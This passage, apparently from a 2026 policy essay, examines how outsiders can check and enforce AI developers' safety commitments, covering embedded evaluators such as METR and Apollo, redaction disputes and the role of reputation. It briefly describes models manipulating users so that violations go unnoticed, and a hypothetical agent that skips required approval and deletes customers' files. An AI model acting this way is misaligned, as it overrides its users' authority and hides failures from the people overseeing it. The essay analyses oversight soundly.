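An enforcer can't use its standing if it never learns of the breach. Chan describes several reasons outsiders may struggle to tell whether a model follows its specification. People may not notice a violation, especially if the model has manipulated them. Tests can miss the conditions in which safeguards fail, such as very long conversations. One incident doesn't show whether a problem is rare or systematic.

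Developers also don't always test the behavior they describe. Chan notes that OpenAI, in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, discussed how it kept the model from destroying data but did not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should. Pausing for approval is very close to what the developer promised in the running example.

Chan wants developers to publish test results for each behavior in a specification, report how models behave after release, and keep a public list of serious violations. A customer could then have seen the 8% failure rate before buying the agent. He concedes that it may not be clear whether 95% adherence is good or whether 98% is meaningfully better.

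Outsiders are good at catching broken commitments when a developer promises a number and then publishes the result, because anyone can compare the two. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

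The opposing view is that only people inside the company can know enough. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators access like an employee's, partly "to verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". In October Anthropic announced that it had begun doing this with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors.

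Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

METR's first results show how much this access can reveal. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found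 it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

A lawyer could argue that Anthropic's public statement was misleading by omission. The case would be difficult because the company's best estimate was below two, but no outsider could have considered it without METR.

The same episode shows the arrangement's limits. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked for the full report. Anthropic refused, saying the redacted material could help other developers move faster. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne asked again on December 4 for a confidential copy.

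OpenAI's evaluators have less time and access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements the company signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as pilots. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It negotiated the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. By early December it was using that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers cited by EconoTimes warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

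None of these evaluators can sue over a broken commitment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that the social ties METR's staff have to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges is right about METR's authority. The criticism of its independence has some merit, although METR took no payment for the work and published a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's own.

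Under the definition of accountability used in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), somebody must be able to see what an organization does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Evaluators can see what a developer does and, to a small extent, make it justify itself. An attorney general can impose consequences but has no staff inside the company.

METR and an attorney general could work together without any new standing rule. METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic redacted something important to METR's conclusions, and an attorney general could use that disclosure to decide what to subpoena. Employees could also provide information, and Anthropic has a policy that protects staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

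Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verification because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. This is a strong objection to enforcing a general statement that risk is low, but a weak objection to enforcing the sentence in the running example, because a tester can count how often the agent asks.

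A public record of who first discovered each known breach would show whether inside access helps enforcers find breaches. A few cases already suggest a mixed answer. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own documents, and Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack on its systems. The evaluators have had inside access for too short a time for a fair comparison.

### Many enforcers or one

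The main argument for having many enforcers is that any single one may fail. Another, shown in the table, is that no enforcer does everything well. The attorney general can get the test results, the customer can recover the value of the files, and the trust enforcer can act before the release.

The argument for having one enforcer is that developers need consistent instructions. Suppose a California judge decides that deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, and a Dutch judge decides that it is not. The developer would probably have to follow the stricter reading everywhere or maintain two versions of the agent. It might also have to pay a state penalty, compensation and investors' damages for the same ten days, and no single court would have judged whether the total was fair.

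Rost's comparison of six ways of governing AI gives some support to both sides. He gave his highest grade for accountability to the regulation of medical AI by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, a single agency that reviews evidence before a product goes on sale and can order recalls. American courts' use of software to predict reoffending scored lower because nobody monitors these tools nationally. But he rated that patchwork adequate at surviving failures, since no single mistake can disable it. The grades are his own judgments, and he offers the patterns only as hypotheses.

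Enforcers seem less likely to make conflicting demands when they can only hold a developer to its own words. Every enforcer in the table would want either the agent to ask or the developer to stop claiming that it does. Most conflicts so far, such as the opposing lawsuits over whether developers should slow down, come from people who want to change a developer's conduct in some way other than holding it to its word.

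OpenAI's current lawsuits may show how serious the problem of conflicting court orders is. California, Florida and the eight states that sued in October all want orders governing how the company develops or tests its models. If several of them win and the orders contradict each other, the case for a single enforcer, or at least a single court, would be stronger. If the orders mostly overlap, that would suggest the industry has exaggerated the problem.

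### Whether reputation and customers are enough

Developers began publishing these documents though no law required them to. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised evaluators access, Sam Altman also made that pledge for OpenAI.

Reputation can also work faster than a court. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, 2026. Four weeks later it said it had changed several safety practices and was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). California did not sue over the attack until November. The discovery that one of OpenAI's new models might have reached a critical level of hacking ability also contributed to the company's decision, and fear of lawsuits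 may have too.

Customers can also apply pressure without a lawsuit. Chan expects hospitals and governments to prefer developers that can show their models behave as described, which would reward developers for providing better evidence. In the running example, a business that read about the deleted files could switch to a competitor the same day.

The evidence is much less encouraging when a company breaks its word without a visible accident. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments when it dropped the pause, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had scaled them back. Investors still bought about $81 billion of its shares nine months later. They may have accepted Anthropic's explanation or cared more about its revenue.

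Altman's pledge is a more recent test. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that he had promised outside researchers "employee level" access and that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing good partners, but concludes that the pilot does not meet the pledge and notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the pledge. OpenAI may still expand access, but so far the visible consequence of falling short has been a few critical articles.

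A more basic weakness of reputation is that people can punish a developer only for what they know about. If the agent in the running example had deleted nothing, the 8% figure would have stayed in the developer's files and no customer would have left. Competition makes this worse. Two researchers whom Gallagher quotes predicted in 2024 that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient".

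Sales figures could settle much of this. If business customers cut their spending after credible reports of a broken commitment that had hurt nobody, there would be reason to trust reputation more than the current evidence justifies. Developers have those figures but do not publish them by customer. Large buyers' contracts would also be useful evidence, because a hospital that cared about a specification would ask for the right to end the contract if the developer broke it.
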